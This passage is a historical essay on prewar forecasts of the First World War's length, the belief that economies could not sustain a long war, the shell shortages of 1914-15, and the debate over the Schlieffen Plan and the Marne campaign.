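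Bloch then worked out what would happen to men who attacked across open ground. According to one calculation he cited, 100 men in a trench could hit 336 of 400 attackers while they crossed the last 300 yards. The 64 who reached the trench would then face 100 defenders. He therefore thought an attacker needed at least eight times as many men. Foch claimed that faster rifles favoured the attacker, but he had compared only how many bullets each side fired, while Bloch considered how many would hit someone.

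Bloch also used a Prussian general's figures to estimate what artillery would do to 10,000 men advancing 2,200 yards towards a fortified position. The guns would fire 1,450 rounds and scatter 275,000 bullets and fragments, of which 10,330 would hit, or slightly more than one for each man. This calculation assumes that the attackers keep walking and that frightened gunners under fire can match the general's figures. Bloch defended the second assumption with evidence from a recent civil war in Chile, where companies with modern rifles had put 82 enemies out of action for every 34 hit by companies with old ones.

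Ivan Bloch thought troops would attack at first, believing they were fighting under the old conditions, but the slaughter would be so terrible that they would give up attacking for good. Everyone would dig in, and "the spade will be as indispensable to a soldier as his rifle." A strip of ground a thousand paces wide, which nobody could cross alive, would separate the two sides. He also expected armies to be too large to manage, since the two alliances could put more than ten million men in the field, many of them reservists.

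Bloch expected that neither army would be able to win, and that the outcome would depend on how long the people at home could endure hunger and keep the troops supplied. He estimated that Germany, relying on its own wheat, would be without bread for 102 days a year, and that feeding all the armies would cost £4 million a day. His economic argument that no modern society could sustain such a war became more influential than his analysis of tactics.

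Bloch based his forecast of the war's length partly on Moltke's, so the two are not independent. He told Stead that Moltke thought a war could not be decided in less than two years, and his preface also cited Moltke's view that a future war would last many years.

### What Bloch got right and wrong

The western front at the end of 1914 looked much as Bloch had described it. Civilian endurance also mattered. In *Failure of Imagination?*, Farrugia (2013) attributes Germany's defeat mainly to military causes but considers the collapse of support at home a major factor.

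He was most wrong about what soldiers would tolerate. He expected one or two massacres to end attacks, but the French army kept attacking for years after suffering enormous losses in 1914. He also expected most officers to die within weeks and their armies to become helpless mobs. Many officers did die, but the armies replaced them. He considered modern city dwellers too nervous to bear a long war, but they endured several years of it.

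Bloch misjudged fortresses too. He estimated that an army would need at least 120 days to take a modern one, but in 1914 the Germans took Liège and Namur within weeks. He also thought Russia could withstand a war better than other countries because it exported four million tons of grain a year, but the Russian monarchy was the first to fall, in 1917, after bread ran short in the capital. Bloch had warned, however, that mobilisation would disrupt the railways that carried food to cities in both Russia and Germany.

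Bloch is best remembered for saying that war had become impossible. Farrugia argues that readers misunderstood him and that he meant only that war made no sense. The English title encouraged the misunderstanding. Bloch's translator later said that the publishers had imposed the title, but Stead wrote in the preface that he had chosen it himself.

But Bloch himself declared in the interview that there would be no war in the future, then almost immediately conceded that nations might still try one and destroy themselves. (Stead called his text a "free rendering" of their conversations, so the wording may be partly Stead's.) Bloch was more careful in his own preface, warning that war might break out suddenly even though everyone could see it would be ruinous. His settled view seems to have been that no government could rationally choose a great war. This was a reasonable judgement about the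 likely consequences, but it was no basis for predicting whether governments would choose one anyway.

### Kitchener and the New Armies

Field Marshal Kitchener, who had made his name in colonial wars, joined the British cabinet in early August 1914 and told his colleagues to prepare for a war of at least three years. The cabinet let him start raising a mass army of volunteers, the New Armies, almost without argument. This is hard to reconcile with a later historian's remark, quoted by Morgan-Owen, that nobody took his forecast too seriously.

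Kitchener left little written explanation of his three-year estimate, so historians usually reconstruct his reasoning from his plans. He doubted that France and Russia could beat Germany quickly, and he knew that Britain would need a long time to train and equip a large army from almost nothing. He therefore wanted the New Armies to reach full strength in the third year of the war, around 1917, when the other armies would be worn out and Britain could win the war and have the greatest say over the peace.

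The war did last more than three years, and Britain's volunteers mattered greatly to its outcome, but they had to fight before 1917. Some New Army divisions fought in 1915, and many more attacked on the Somme in July 1916, when the French urgently needed relief at Verdun.

His forecast is less impressive than the earlier ones because he made it after the war had started. It also helped bring about a long war, because it led Britain to train hundreds of thousands of new soldiers, which gave France a good reason to hold on and Britain the means to keep fighting. It came too late to influence the decision to fight or the other powers' war plans, which were already in motion.

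### How soldiers answered Bloch

Some soldiers took Bloch's work seriously. He told Stead that a council of experts under Russia's war minister had found some mistakes in it but wanted every staff officer to have it. Conan Doyle (1901) wrote in *The Military Lessons of the War* that soldiers had read Bloch "with profit and admiration". The Royal United Services Institution, a British society for the study of military affairs, invited him to debate his ideas in London in July 1901.

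Many officers were unimpressed by Bloch, particularly in Germany, where Farrugia reports that most considered him a dilettante without experience of war. The military historian Hans Delbrück called his work uncritical and amateurish. Bloch replied that his critics had little relevant experience either. In an article that New Zealand's Alexandra Herald excerpted as *The Experts in War* (1903), he wrote that nine out of ten "experienced" soldiers had fought only colonial campaigns, if they had fought at all. He also believed that military training discouraged original thought.

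Colonel Maude, a British officer and writer, complained that British newspapers had spread Bloch's theories during the Boer War and given the army a "fit of nerves", according to the Timaru Herald's *The Corruption of Our Army* (1901). He said that 300 Boers had once held up a brigade of 3,000 men. He thought that victory went to troops who could bear losses, so an army that learned to avoid them would never win decisively.

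Military opinion was divided. According to the Evening Star's *War Notes from London*, a German general answered Bloch by saying that the war in South Africa had taught soldiers practically nothing new. But Lord Roberts, the British commander-in-chief, said that same summer that troops in the old close formations would be courting death within 2,500 yards of enemy riflemen.

Maude was right that men could learn to bear appalling losses, but in 1914 this did not bring the decisive victories he expected. Bloch foresaw that attacks would rarely be decisive, but he was wrong to think this would stop commanders from ordering them or men from carrying them out. The war was long and extremely bloody because it combined the deadlock Bloch expected with the endurance Maude demanded.

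Major C. E. Webber did not reject Bloch's work outright, but in the Royal United Services Institution's journal in 1901 he doubted that any European power would rely on its neighbours' common sense. He expected national anger, stirred up by newspapers, to outweigh evidence that war was no longer worthwhile. This was a strong reply to the claim that war had become impossible. It also left every general staff with a reason to keep planning, since a state whose neighbour might attack anyway needed a plan even if it accepted everything Bloch wrote about rifles.

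### Planning for a war with no foreseeable end

A general staff could work out which trains would leave on the fifth day of mobilisation, but it could not plan the third year of a war in such detail because that would depend on harvests, loans, allies and public patience. Morgan-Owen suggests that military life trained officers to concentrate on what they could organise.

Delbrück had argued that Frederick the Great of Prussia survived in the eighteenth century by wearing his enemies down and avoiding battle where he could. But The American Interest's *The Strategic Consequences of the World War* (2014) points out that this strategy had exhausted Prussia's economy. Schlieffen and his followers believed that Germany could not sustain a long war against France, Russia and possibly Britain, so they took the elder Moltke's forecast of a long war as a reason to look harder for a quick victory.

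The forecasters offered soldiers little help. Moltke wanted a bigger army, Bloch wanted governments to settle their disputes without war, and Engels was content to let the old order ruin itself. Bloch's work did, however, help persuade the Tsar to back the 1899 peace conference at The Hague.

Even so, governments could have done far more to prepare. They could have stored food and raw materials and arranged for factories to make more shells, even without knowing whether a war would last two years or five. Such preparations required generals to share their work with civilian ministries. Bloch told Stead about a French minister, Burdeau, who had appointed a committee of economists to study how France would feed its people in wartime. The army objected strongly, and the government suspended the inquiry indefinitely.

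The elder Moltke's planning had also shown that a commander who feared a long war could choose differently. Before he retired as chief of staff in 1888, he had intended to split the army between east and west and fight largely on the defensive. This meant giving up hope of complete victory, which the General Staff was no longer willing to do after Schlieffen's appointment.

### Hindsight and the forecasts that failed

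These men look wise partly because historians know how the war turned out and have searched earlier writing for anything that resembles it. Many other people made predictions too. Clarke, in *The Shape of Wars to Come*, counts at least a dozen accounts of the coming great war by British, French and German writers in 1900 and 1901 alone. In one, the German author Karl Eisenhart imagined fast cruisers destroying British trade before Britain's defeat. In another, Colonel Maude described a French invasion of Britain. Such stories became so common that in 1909 P. G. Wodehouse published a parody, quoted by Morgan-Owen, in which nine armies invade England at once.

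With so many forecasts, a few were likely to come close by luck. Suppose twenty writers had each picked a length for the war at random, from six months to ten years in half-year steps. On average, two of them would have chosen four or four and a half years, and so come within six months of the actual length. Engels's forecast of three to four years could have been such a lucky guess.

Moltke and Bloch described how the war would become long, which makes their success harder to attribute to luck. Moltke expected great powers to survive defeats that would once have ended a war, and Bloch expected firepower and trenches to prevent a decision. Both things happened. But neither man had a reliable way to tell his good predictions from his bad ones. Bloch used the same kind of calculation to correctly predict the deadlock and wrongly predict the end of infantry attacks.

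A reader in 1910 also could not simply have trusted the more pessimistic writers, because the fears of invasion that Wodehouse mocked were pessimistic too, and no army invaded Britain. Bloch's reputation among soldiers rose only after 1918, when the British theorists J. F. C. Fuller and B. H. Liddell Hart praised him. Farrugia, drawing on the historian Michael Welch, notes that both men wanted to show that the British army had cut itself off from science, and Bloch, a civilian whose warnings the generals had rejected, suited their argument well.

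## Why many thought modern economies could not sustain a long war

Bloch thought no modern society could bear the cost of a long war, so he wanted governments not to start one. Many soldiers took a similar view of the economy but concluded that the next war would have to be short. Their argument had four steps:

1. An industrial country lives by trade and credit. Its factories need imported materials and foreign customers, and its firms run on borrowed money.
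2. A great war stops trade and credit.
3. Without trade and credit, a country cannot keep millions of men in the field.
4. A great war must therefore end within months.

Even someone who thought no army could storm a trench could accept all of this.

### Schlieffen's essay of 1909

Schlieffen gave the best-known version of this argument after he retired, in a January 1909 essay on modern war in the German magazine *Deutsche Revue*. The Kaiser read it aloud to a gathering of officers on New Year's Day, according to *War at the Present Day*, a report in New Zealand's *Manawatu Herald* that May.

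Schlieffen accepted that frontal attacks would be indecisive and would prolong a campaign, but he called long wars impossible for a nation that depended on "the unbroken continuance of trade and industry". He argued that supporting millions of soldiers would cost billions of marks, so no country could afford to win by wearing its enemy down. The passage appears in *Deductions from the World War* (1918) by Freytag-Loringhoven, deputy chief of the German General Staff, who admitted that the world had "contrary to expectation" proved able to endure a long war.

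When Schlieffen called a long war "impossible," he could have meant that any such war would collapse by itself or that Germany could not afford one. In the first case, Germany had no special need to hurry, because the fighting would stop whatever its generals did. In the second, its generals had to win quickly, though that need did not guarantee that they could. Schlieffen probably meant mostly the second, since his remedy was a huge attack on the enemy's front and both flanks.

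In a passage quoted by the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the German army's service regulations of 1 January 1910 used the same reasoning to predict that "war would finish quickly". They cited the call-up of every fit man, the difficulty of feeding so many soldiers, the expense, and the disruption of trade, industry and agriculture. In 1890, the elder Moltke had expected such mass armies to make wars longer.

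### Ministers, bankers and the panic of July 1914

Civilians made the argument too. In July 1914 Grey warned that a war between four great powers would disrupt trade so badly that European credit and industry would collapse completely, whoever won. Rauchensteiner (2014), in *The First World War*, quotes the warning and remarks that politicians found such predictions very hard to accept. Grey was trying to prevent a war, so he had reason to describe the danger in strong terms. But Rudolf von Havenstein, president of Germany's central bank, the Reichsbank, also warned the leading German banks that year that a war could leave them short of ready money.

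In the last week of July 1914, the collapse seemed to be starting. Investors across Europe sold shares and bonds to get gold (Dayen 2014). The London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July and stayed closed for five months, and the New York Stock Exchange closed for about four.

Some British planners hoped to use this fragility as a weapon. The historian Nicholas Lambert argues that the Admiralty planned to cut Germany's telegraph cables and all its seaborne trade so that its economy would quickly collapse. In his account, the cabinet approved the strategy in 1912 but abandoned it for a slower blockade soon after the war began, because London's financiers objected and ministers feared the reaction of neutral countries, especially the United States. Morgan-Owen doubts that many people expected sea power to work quickly. If Lambert is right, though, the war never tested the economic argument in its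 most severe form, because Britain did not do all the damage it could.

### Angell's claim that conquest does not pay

The British journalist Norman Angell also wrote about trade and credit in *The Great Illusion*, and people easily confuse his argument with the case for a short war. According to Jones's *The Economics of War and Conquest* (1915), Angell argued that a nation's wealth does not depend on its military power. As evidence he pointed to bond prices, which showed that investors considered almost defenceless countries such as Holland safer than Russia or Germany.

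Angell also argued that a conqueror could not profit from looting. If German troops emptied the Bank of England, they would wreck the credit system that German firms also relied on, and Germany would lose far more than it gained. He thought that under modern conditions a victor could not collect tribute either.

Angell's claims are about what a winner gains and imply nothing about how long winning takes. Two governments could fight for ten years over something that would enrich neither of them. Schlieffen could have believed that victory over France would be very profitable and still have thought that Germany could not pay for a long war. Rauchensteiner treats Angell's book as a different version of the idea behind Grey's warning. Angell and Grey did both believe that modern economies were closely connected. But the long war that followed counts against the forecast of quick collapse, while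 its cost, if anything, supported Angell's claim about profit.

### Why Germany did not stockpile

The belief in a short war affected what the German army bought. The younger Moltke failed to persuade the Prussian War Ministry to approve long-term stocks. According to 1914-1918-Online's article on German planning, ministry officials thought modern economic life was too sensitive for the side beaten early to keep fighting. On that assumption, stores for a second or third year would be a waste of money.

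The ministry's version of the argument depended on one side losing early, whereas Schlieffen's depended only on war being expensive. The ministry's version also suited the chancellor, who wanted to limit military spending for financial and domestic reasons. Officials under pressure to save money may readily believe that a war will be short, so it is hard to know how much of the refusal came from economic theory.

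Food planning went no better. From 1906 onward the War Ministry, the Interior Ministry and the General Staff regularly discussed how to feed Germany in wartime, but the historian Avner Offer judges that the practical result was "almost nil". He blames rivalry between offices and the General Staff's reluctance to admit that economic pressure could hurt Germany. The second explanation fits badly with Moltke, who had spared the Netherlands because he feared such pressure, though his staff may not have shared his concern.

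Other countries were no better prepared. In *Economic Planning before 1914* (1914-1918-Online, 2014), the historian Martin Horn finds sustained discussion of economic preparations only in Britain. Austria-Hungary had made no arrangements to feed its troops or civilians. France mined most of its iron ore in the Briey basin, close to the German border, and lost the basin in the opening weeks of the war. In 1919 a parliamentary commission asked the head of the French heavy industry association whether industrialists had ever discussed economic planning for war, and he replied, "In all sincerity, no".

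Horn accepts that belief in a short war helps to explain this neglect, but gives equal attention to the weakness of governments. In 1913 government spending was 10 per cent of national income in France, 9.8 per cent in Germany and 8.1 per cent in Britain. Governments of that size did not run factories or ration bread, and few people thought they should. Even a war minister certain that the fighting would last three years would have had no office to plan for it.

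### How governments found the money

Before the war, people could exchange banknotes for gold at the central bank, which therefore had to limit how many notes it issued. If everyone asked for gold at once, the bank would run out. France, Germany and Russia expected to stop exchanging notes for gold when war came. A central bank that no longer had to hand over gold could issue new notes and lend them to the government.

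Officials had worked out some of the details of financing a war well in advance. The French treasury and the Bank of France negotiated secret terms for wartime advances in 1890 and renewed them every six months, according to 1914-1918-Online's article on French war finance. A further agreement followed in 1911. The Reichsbank planned to lend against short-term government bills. While Schlieffen was calling a war of exhaustion unaffordable, bankers were already preparing a way to pay for one, though probably not for one lasting four years.

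Germany and France also built up their gold reserves. Germany's rose from 596 million marks in 1905 to 1.17 billion in 1913, and France's grew by 80 per cent between 1897 and 1913. The gold was supposed to hold down inflation and calm the public.

The thousands of millions that Schlieffen expected a long war to cost were also less of an obstacle than they looked, because a government at war spends most of its money at home. It pays soldiers, farmers and shell makers, then taxes or borrows much of the money back. It can keep doing this as long as the country has food, coal, steel and labour to buy. If it issues too much money, prices rise and savings lose value, but the army can keep fighting.

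The British government spent £197.5 million in the financial year 1913-14 and £2,696 million in 1917-18, nearly fourteen times as much. According to 1914-1918-Online's article on British war finance, revenue covered less than 30 per cent of spending from 1914-15 to 1918-19, and borrowing covered the rest.

Foreign purchases were a harder problem, since American suppliers did not want notes that Britain or France could print at will. Britain had to borrow in New York and persuade Wall Street that it would pay every bill on time. In the autumn of 1915 the economist John Maynard Keynes, then at the Treasury, and his superior Sir John Bradbury argued that Britain could only just struggle on until 31 March 1916. *We can conquer unemployment* (Clarke, 2012) reports that their warning did not impress David Lloyd George. Britain fought for more than two and a half years after that date, but from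 April 1917 it had the United States as an ally, and nobody can be sure how long it would have lasted otherwise.

Germany had far less foreign credit to lose. The *Wall Street Journal* declared it bankrupt in July 1915 and thought the war might end by October, according to a New Zealand newspaper report, *Duration of the War* (1915). The *Journal* said the Reichsbank's gold was only for show and the paper mark would be nearly worthless in world trade within six months. Even if that was right, Germany paid its soldiers and munitions workers in marks, and the blockade left it able to buy little overseas.

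### Materials, workers and the open sea

The premise that war stops trade was roughly true for Germany and mostly false for its enemies. Britain and France could still import by sea, and American banks helped to finance them. 1914-1918-Online's article on war finance notes how little Germany and its allies could borrow abroad. Freytag-Loringhoven thought the Allies' access to the sea explained why German victories that would once have been decisive brought peace no nearer. He was writing for a German public that wanted to know why the war wasn't over, and sea power was a more comfortable explanation than bad planning. But Russia did recover from severe defeats in the summer of 1915 and attacked again the next year with newly equipped armies.

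At first, American factories contributed less than the publicity suggested. Scientific American's *War of the Manufacturing Machines, 1916* quotes a contemporary assessment that the "loudly advertised" ammunition contracts had produced practically insignificant results.

Germany's experience is a better test of the premise that an army cannot fight on without normal trade. Cut off from overseas supplies, Germany worried most about nitrates, which it needed for explosives, and copper, which it needed for the bands that made shells grip a gun's rifling. The War Ministry set up a raw materials agency as soon as the war began. Chemical firms made nitrates from ammonia produced by the process that Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch had developed before the war. Shell makers replaced steel with cast iron. German troops also held Belgium, the coal and industrial district of northern France and much of Russian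 Poland, which added to Germany's resources and reduced those of its enemies.

Labour was short everywhere because the armies had taken so many skilled men. Women filled many of their places, including in Britain's shell factories. In effect, the belligerents moved workers and machines from peacetime to war production. By ordering shells, governments restarted much of the machinery that Schlieffen had imagined would stand idle until peace.

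Freytag-Loringhoven conceded that the American Civil War might have served as a warning to the Germans. The North blockaded the South, which had almost no navy, and tried to paralyse its economy. The South still held out for four years, slightly less than Germany did in the First World War. Before 1914, however, a believer in the economic argument could have replied that the South was an agricultural society and that industrial Germany would break sooner.

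### The shell crises of 1914 and 1915

Short-war planning did its most immediate damage in the supply of artillery ammunition. Most European armies had doubled their stocks after the wars fought since 1899, and by 1914 they held between 1,000 and 1,500 rounds for each gun. They thought this would last about six months, according to Strachan's *Shells Crisis of 1915* (2016). That allowed each gun an average of six to eight rounds a day. The French 75-millimetre gun could fire twenty rounds a minute, so firing continuously at that rate would have used up its stock in 50 to 75 minutes.

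France ran short of shells within six weeks, during the Battle of the Marne, and Britain, Germany and others ran short by November. If the French used a six-month supply in six weeks, their guns were firing at about four times the planned rate. This is only a rough estimate, because an army runs short before it runs out. Commanders began to limit how many shells each gun could fire in a day.

Planners expected a war of movement, in which a battery could fire only what it carried or could fetch from nearby, so they thought transport would limit consumption before factories did. Trenches removed that limit because the guns stayed in one place and railways could bring shells up to them. There were also more targets. Gunners now had to destroy earthworks as well, which required heavy guns and high explosive, but most of the stock was shrapnel, meant for infantry in the open. Doubling the stock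 of shrapnel would have helped in September but would have been of limited use against trenches by December.

A small stock of shells was not necessarily foolish. Shells go out of date, and Strachan argues that the speed at which industry could convert to war production mattered more. The armies were badly prepared for this conversion. State arsenals made nearly all the shells, while private firms lacked machine tools and skilled men and wanted guaranteed profits before they would convert their plants.

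Rushed production lowered the quality of shells. French firms made shells in two parts to simplify the work, and some exploded in the barrel and killed the gun's crew, as did some German cast-iron shells. Others failed to explode.

Russia was among the worst off. Its War Ministry had prepared for a war of two to six months. According to the history site WWI Today, the French ambassador, Maurice Paléologue, learned in mid-December 1914 that Russia was short of rifles as well as ammunition. Russian businessmen set up a war industries committee, but the government was reluctant to work with it.

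Germany had overcome its first shortage by the spring of 1915, and in the autumn of 1916 the army demanded another large increase in output, known as the Hindenburg Programme. German factories made 343,000 shells a month in 1914 and 11 million a month in 1918, an increase of about thirtyfold in a country under blockade. Scientific American, the source of these monthly figures, warns that wartime statistics vary greatly.

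Britain had the greatest political trouble. Before the war, the War Office had favoured light field guns over heavy ones, and the Treasury had paid for as little as possible. The Western Front Association's *The Munitionette's First Heavy Shell* adds that Britain had no reserve of ammunition and no industry that could make shells quickly. In March 1915 British gunners opened the attack at Neuve Chapelle with a 35-minute bombardment. The historian Martin Gilbert, cited in *The Shell Scandal, 1915*, calculated that the bombardment used more shells than the army had fired in the whole Boer War. The offensive failed, and the British commander, Sir John French, blamed a lack of munitions.

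Another attack failed at Aubers Ridge on 9 May, where many of the shells were defective. French had confided his views to Charles Repington, the military correspondent of *The Times*, and on 14 May the paper blamed defeat on the shortage. *This Day In History* credits the article with forcing the Liberal government to give way to a coalition. Strachan, more cautiously, says the government fell partly for this reason. The coalition created a Ministry of Munitions under Lloyd George, which took control of production and worked with private firms towards national targets. French lost his command at the end of the year. His complaints had served his own interests, since generals everywhere were using the shortage to excuse failed attacks, but Strachan thinks the generals did need more guns and shells.

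Six months of shells were enough only for the short war that planners hoped to fight. The size of the stocks doesn't prove that every planner expected a short war, because money, obsolescence and the state of the factories would also have kept stocks small. The timing of the shortages mattered at least as much as their size. The main armies all ran low within about three months of one another, just before winter reduced the fighting, so none of them could take full advantage of an enemy's shortage. If only one side had run out, the war might have ended in the winter of 1914, much as the economic argument predicted. Instead, both sides had time to convert their industry to war production, which they completed by 1916, and this kept them fighting for four more years.

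## The Schlieffen Plan and whether it could have worked

Schlieffen believed that Germany could not sustain a long war, so it had to beat two enemies quickly. He described his method in 1901 after a staff ride, an exercise in which officers fought an imaginary campaign on maps or over real ground. Germany's position between France and Russia was an advantage, he argued, because railways would let the same troops fight first one enemy and then the other. Germany would waste that advantage if it split its army and met each enemy outnumbered. *The Schlieffen Plan* (Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross, 2014) collects archival evidence of this kind, along with the surviving German deployment plans and essays by several historians.

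### The memorandum of December 1905

Schlieffen's famous memorandum covers only the western half of this scheme. He dated it December 1905 but wrote most of it in the first weeks of 1906, just after retiring. His son-in-law took it to the younger Moltke that February. Schlieffen assumed that Germany would fight only France, and added a supplement in case Britain joined in. He had some reason to leave Russia out. In June 1905 he had told the chancellor that the Russian army, beaten by Japan and shaken by unrest at home, would probably get worse.

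The French had fortified their border with Germany from Verdun to Belfort, so Schlieffen meant to go round the northern end of the fortifications. In 1905 the French parliament voted 193 million francs to modernise the fortresses. Moltke reported a few months after taking office that even the heaviest German guns could not break their armour.

Schlieffen put about seven-eighths of the army on the right, between Metz and Aachen, and left one-eighth in Lorraine. The right wing would pivot on Metz and swing through Belgium and the southern Netherlands into northern France. Wherever the French tried to form a line, the Germans would march round its left flank. If necessary, the outermost troops would pass west of Paris, cross the Seine and turn back east, driving the French army towards Switzerland. Schlieffen wrote that a French attack into Lorraine would be doing Germany a favour, because it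 would take troops away from the north. He had not quite made up his mind about this, since elsewhere in the memorandum he suggested cutting the right wing's march short and turning south to meet such an attack.

In Schlieffen's own exercises, the campaign took longer than the forty days usually given for the plan. In the summer of 1905 he played the German side against some of his best officers. In one version his troops crossed the Seine near Rouen on the 34th day and still had to fight the French south of Paris. In another they passed east of the city and pushed the French to the Swiss border by the 56th day.

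In *The Schlieffen Plan Debate 1999-2011*, Zuber reaches a similar figure from a map the General Staff drew in 1911 to go with the memorandum. The map shows the right wing reaching the Somme on the 31st day, and he estimates that going around Paris would have taken at least twenty more days. The victorious troops would then have had to walk back to a German railhead before they could leave for Russia.

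Schlieffen also needed 96 divisions. The deployment plan for 1905-06 had 72, made up of 26 army corps of two divisions each and 20 reserve divisions. He hoped to form the other 24 from trained reservists once war began, but admitted that the army would probably be too weak even then. He had done something similar in a 1904 exercise, using 36 reserve divisions. When some of his officers objected that these did not exist, he used only 23 in the next exercise.

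Schlieffen left out one possible French response. A Colonel Matthiass had suggested for the 1905 staff ride that the French would thin out their centre and right and extend their left as far as Lille. According to the files, Schlieffen rejected this as contrary to the French national character. Gerhard Gross, who studied the record, suspects that Schlieffen avoided it because it was the most dangerous response to his attack.

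### What Moltke changed

Moltke's decision to spare the Netherlands, Germany's "windpipe", had taken effect by 1908-09, and the surprise attack on Liège entered the plan a year later. About 600,000 men of the First and Second Armies now had to enter Belgium through a corridor a few kilometres wide. But Moltke kept the Dutch route in reserve. Deployment instructions printed by Ehlert and colleagues provided that the First Army would cross Dutch territory, on an explicit order from the high command, if the roads through Liège were still blocked on the twelfth day of mobilisation.

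Moltke also put more troops in Alsace-Lorraine. Schlieffen had expected the French to wait behind their fortresses, but by Moltke's time German intelligence expected them to attack. If the main French army marched into Lorraine, a German right wing hurrying through Belgium would find few of the troops it was supposed to destroy. Moltke wrote that the march through Belgium was only a means to an end, and that he would give it up if the French came out into the open farther south.

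In the plan for 1913-14, the right wing had 26 corps, counting reserve corps, and the left had eight, a ratio of just over three to one. Schlieffen had wanted seven to one.

The greatest change had happened in Russia. In December 1912 Schlieffen, long retired, still advised sending the whole army against France and said that Austria-Hungary's fate would be decided on the Seine. Moltke wrote in the margin that Russia would not hesitate to march into Prussia if Germany left it undefended. Schlieffen had been willing to give up East Prussia for a time, but Moltke kept an army there and strengthened its fortifications. Moltke was right about Russian speed, as the Russians invaded on the sixteenth day of German mobilisation in 1914, before the main German advance through Belgium had begun.

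### Zuber's claim that there was no such plan

For most of the twentieth century, historians had little evidence to work from. Germany's official archive let only trusted researchers see the plans, and British bombers destroyed most of the documents in April 1945. The German historian Gerhard Ritter published Schlieffen's memorandum in 1956 from drafts among Schlieffen's papers and treated it as the plan that Germany had followed. The Soviet Union held other surviving papers, which it returned to East Germany in December 1988. Historians could read them once the Berlin Wall fell a year later. They included an unfinished study by Wilhelm Dieckmann, an archivist who had seen many of the lost plans in the 1930s.

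In 1999 Terence Zuber, a former American army officer, used these papers to argue that there was never a Schlieffen Plan. In his view the memorandum was a plea for a larger army, and the generals who lost the Marne later presented it as a plan for victory that Moltke had ruined. Zuber points out that the memorandum relied on 24 divisions that did not exist, so Germany could not have carried it out. German intelligence in 1906 also thought that Russia could still send about 25 infantry divisions against Germany, which would have made it reckless to leave the east without troops.

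Terence Zuber believes that Schlieffen meant to wait for his enemies and counterattack near the frontier, as he did in his last war game, in November and December 1905. When 33 Russian divisions invaded East Prussia in the game, Schlieffen sent 22 divisions by rail to join the 16 already there, and destroyed the invaders. He then moved troops west, and by the 42nd day had surrounded the main French army in the Ardennes. If Germany had planned to fight like this, the Schlieffen Plan would hardly be evidence that it had wanted a war of aggression.

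Terence Holmes, the first to reply, argued that the memorandum was more flexible than either Ritter or Zuber had supposed, because its target was the French army, wherever it was, and the march round Paris was only one way of reaching it. He also thought that Germany could have raised at least some of the missing divisions after war broke out. Robert Foley added that the War Ministry did raise four new corps within six weeks during the First World War. But training men is harder than raising them, and Schlieffen needed these troops within the first two months.

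Foley's main objection was that Zuber had ignored politics. A chief of staff who thought the Russian army was falling apart, however many divisions it had on paper, might sensibly plan for a war with France alone. Foley also doubted that exercises show what an army intends to do, since their main purpose was to train officers. Reports on the exercises went to every corps with an ordinary "secret" marking, which would be odd for a real war plan. Gross notes that Schlieffen considered the scenario of his last war game unrealistic.

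Gross also found a fuller record of the 1905 staff ride in the papers of General Friedrich von Boetticher, who had copied many of Schlieffen's documents in the early 1930s. Zuber knew the ride from a 1938 article and concluded that German troops in it never entered France, but the fuller record includes the replays in which they crossed the Seine. Gross and Zuber may largely be describing different rounds of the same exercise. Zuber also argued that the memorandum can't have been a state secret because Schlieffen's daughters had kept it among their family papers. Boetticher's papers show that Moltke had the original, which later went into an iron cabinet at the official archive, and that the daughters had drafts and copies.

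The most damaging find was a set of summaries of the deployment plans from 1893 to 1914. According to the instructions for 1906-07, the last that Schlieffen prepared, every army except the Seventh was to wheel left through Belgium in a war with France. The First Army would cover Antwerp while the Second marched on Brussels. An army waiting to be attacked would not deploy this way. The summaries also show that the memorandum was not a sudden departure. The right wing north of Diedenhofen, a town near Luxembourg, grew from eight army corps in the plan for 1904-05 to seventeen a year later.

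Annika Mombauer argued more simply that German officers talked about Schlieffen's plan before anyone needed an excuse. On 10 September 1914, Falkenhayn wrote in his diary, "Schlieffen's notes have come to an end, and so have the wits of Moltke."

Zuber lost the main argument, but he changed what historians mean by the plan. Schlieffen usually kept two deployments ready, and in 1900-01 one of them would have sent 44 divisions east and only 24 west. Gross accepts that the memorandum was guidance for a successor and not a detailed plan of operations. Moltke's department heads said after the war that they had never seen it, and Mombauer prefers to call the plan of 1914 the Moltke Plan. A review of the 2014 volume, StrategyPage's *Book Review*, credits its main essays with showing the strong points of Zuber's thesis as well as its weaknesses. (The English edition lacks Zuber's own chapter, because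 he refused permission to print it.)

The war of 1914 was not a fair test of Schlieffen's memorandum, which assumed that Germany would have 96 divisions and fight only one enemy. Moltke had 68 divisions in the west and faced three great powers.

### The march to the Marne

The first stage went well. Liège fell in time, Alexander von Kluck's First Army did not need the Dutch roads, and the right wing began its advance on 18 August. The First Army, on the outside of the wheel, had the longest route and covered nearly 500 kilometres in under a month. By 1 September, the 31st day, it was well past the Somme. This put the Germans slightly ahead of the 1911 map, so slow marching was not the cause of their failure.

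The German armies' supplies could not keep up. The Belgians had blown up railway bridges and tunnels, and by early September the leading armies were well over 100 kilometres from the nearest working railhead. Supplies had to travel the rest of the way by wagon or on the army's few lorries, many of which had broken down. An army also had tens of thousands of horses, which needed far more food by weight than the men did. The troops lived largely off the land, which was possible because they were crossing rich farmland at harvest time.

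The right wing was also shrinking. It had left troops behind to watch the Belgian army in Antwerp and to besiege the French fortress of Maubeuge, and it had sent two corps to East Prussia. Battle and exhaustion reduced the units that remained. The front they had to cover grew longer as they moved into France, so Kluck gave up any idea of going around Paris and turned southeast, passing east of the city.

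Meanwhile, after the French attacks in Lorraine failed, Joffre used the railways to move troops from his right to his left, where he assembled a new army near Paris. This was roughly what Matthiass had suggested in 1905. A French corps could cross the country by train in a few days, while the Germans opposite had to walk.

On 5 September this new army ran into Kluck's exposed flank. He pulled his corps back from the Marne one after another to face it, which opened a gap of some 40 kilometres between him and Karl von Bülow's Second Army. Only cavalry and a few infantry units held the gap when the British and French marched in. Moltke was in Luxembourg, with poor communications, and knew little of this. He sent a staff officer, Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, to visit the armies by car. On 9 September Bülow decided to retreat, and Hentsch told the First Army to withdraw too, although its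 commanders thought they were winning. The five German armies in the battle lost about 67,000 men in the first ten days of September.

### Why it failed

Soon after the war, German generals settled on the explanation that Moltke had lost it by weakening the right wing. Hermann von Kuhl, who had been Kluck's chief of staff on the Marne, declared around Christmas 1920 that Schlieffen's plan would inevitably have led to victory if the army had kept to it. General Georg Wetzell, who had headed the high command's operations section, thought instead that Moltke had improved the plan, but critics of the generals' explanation found it hard to get a hearing while the archive kept its files closed. Wilhelm Groener, one of Moltke's harshest accusers, had himself worked on the changes he condemned.

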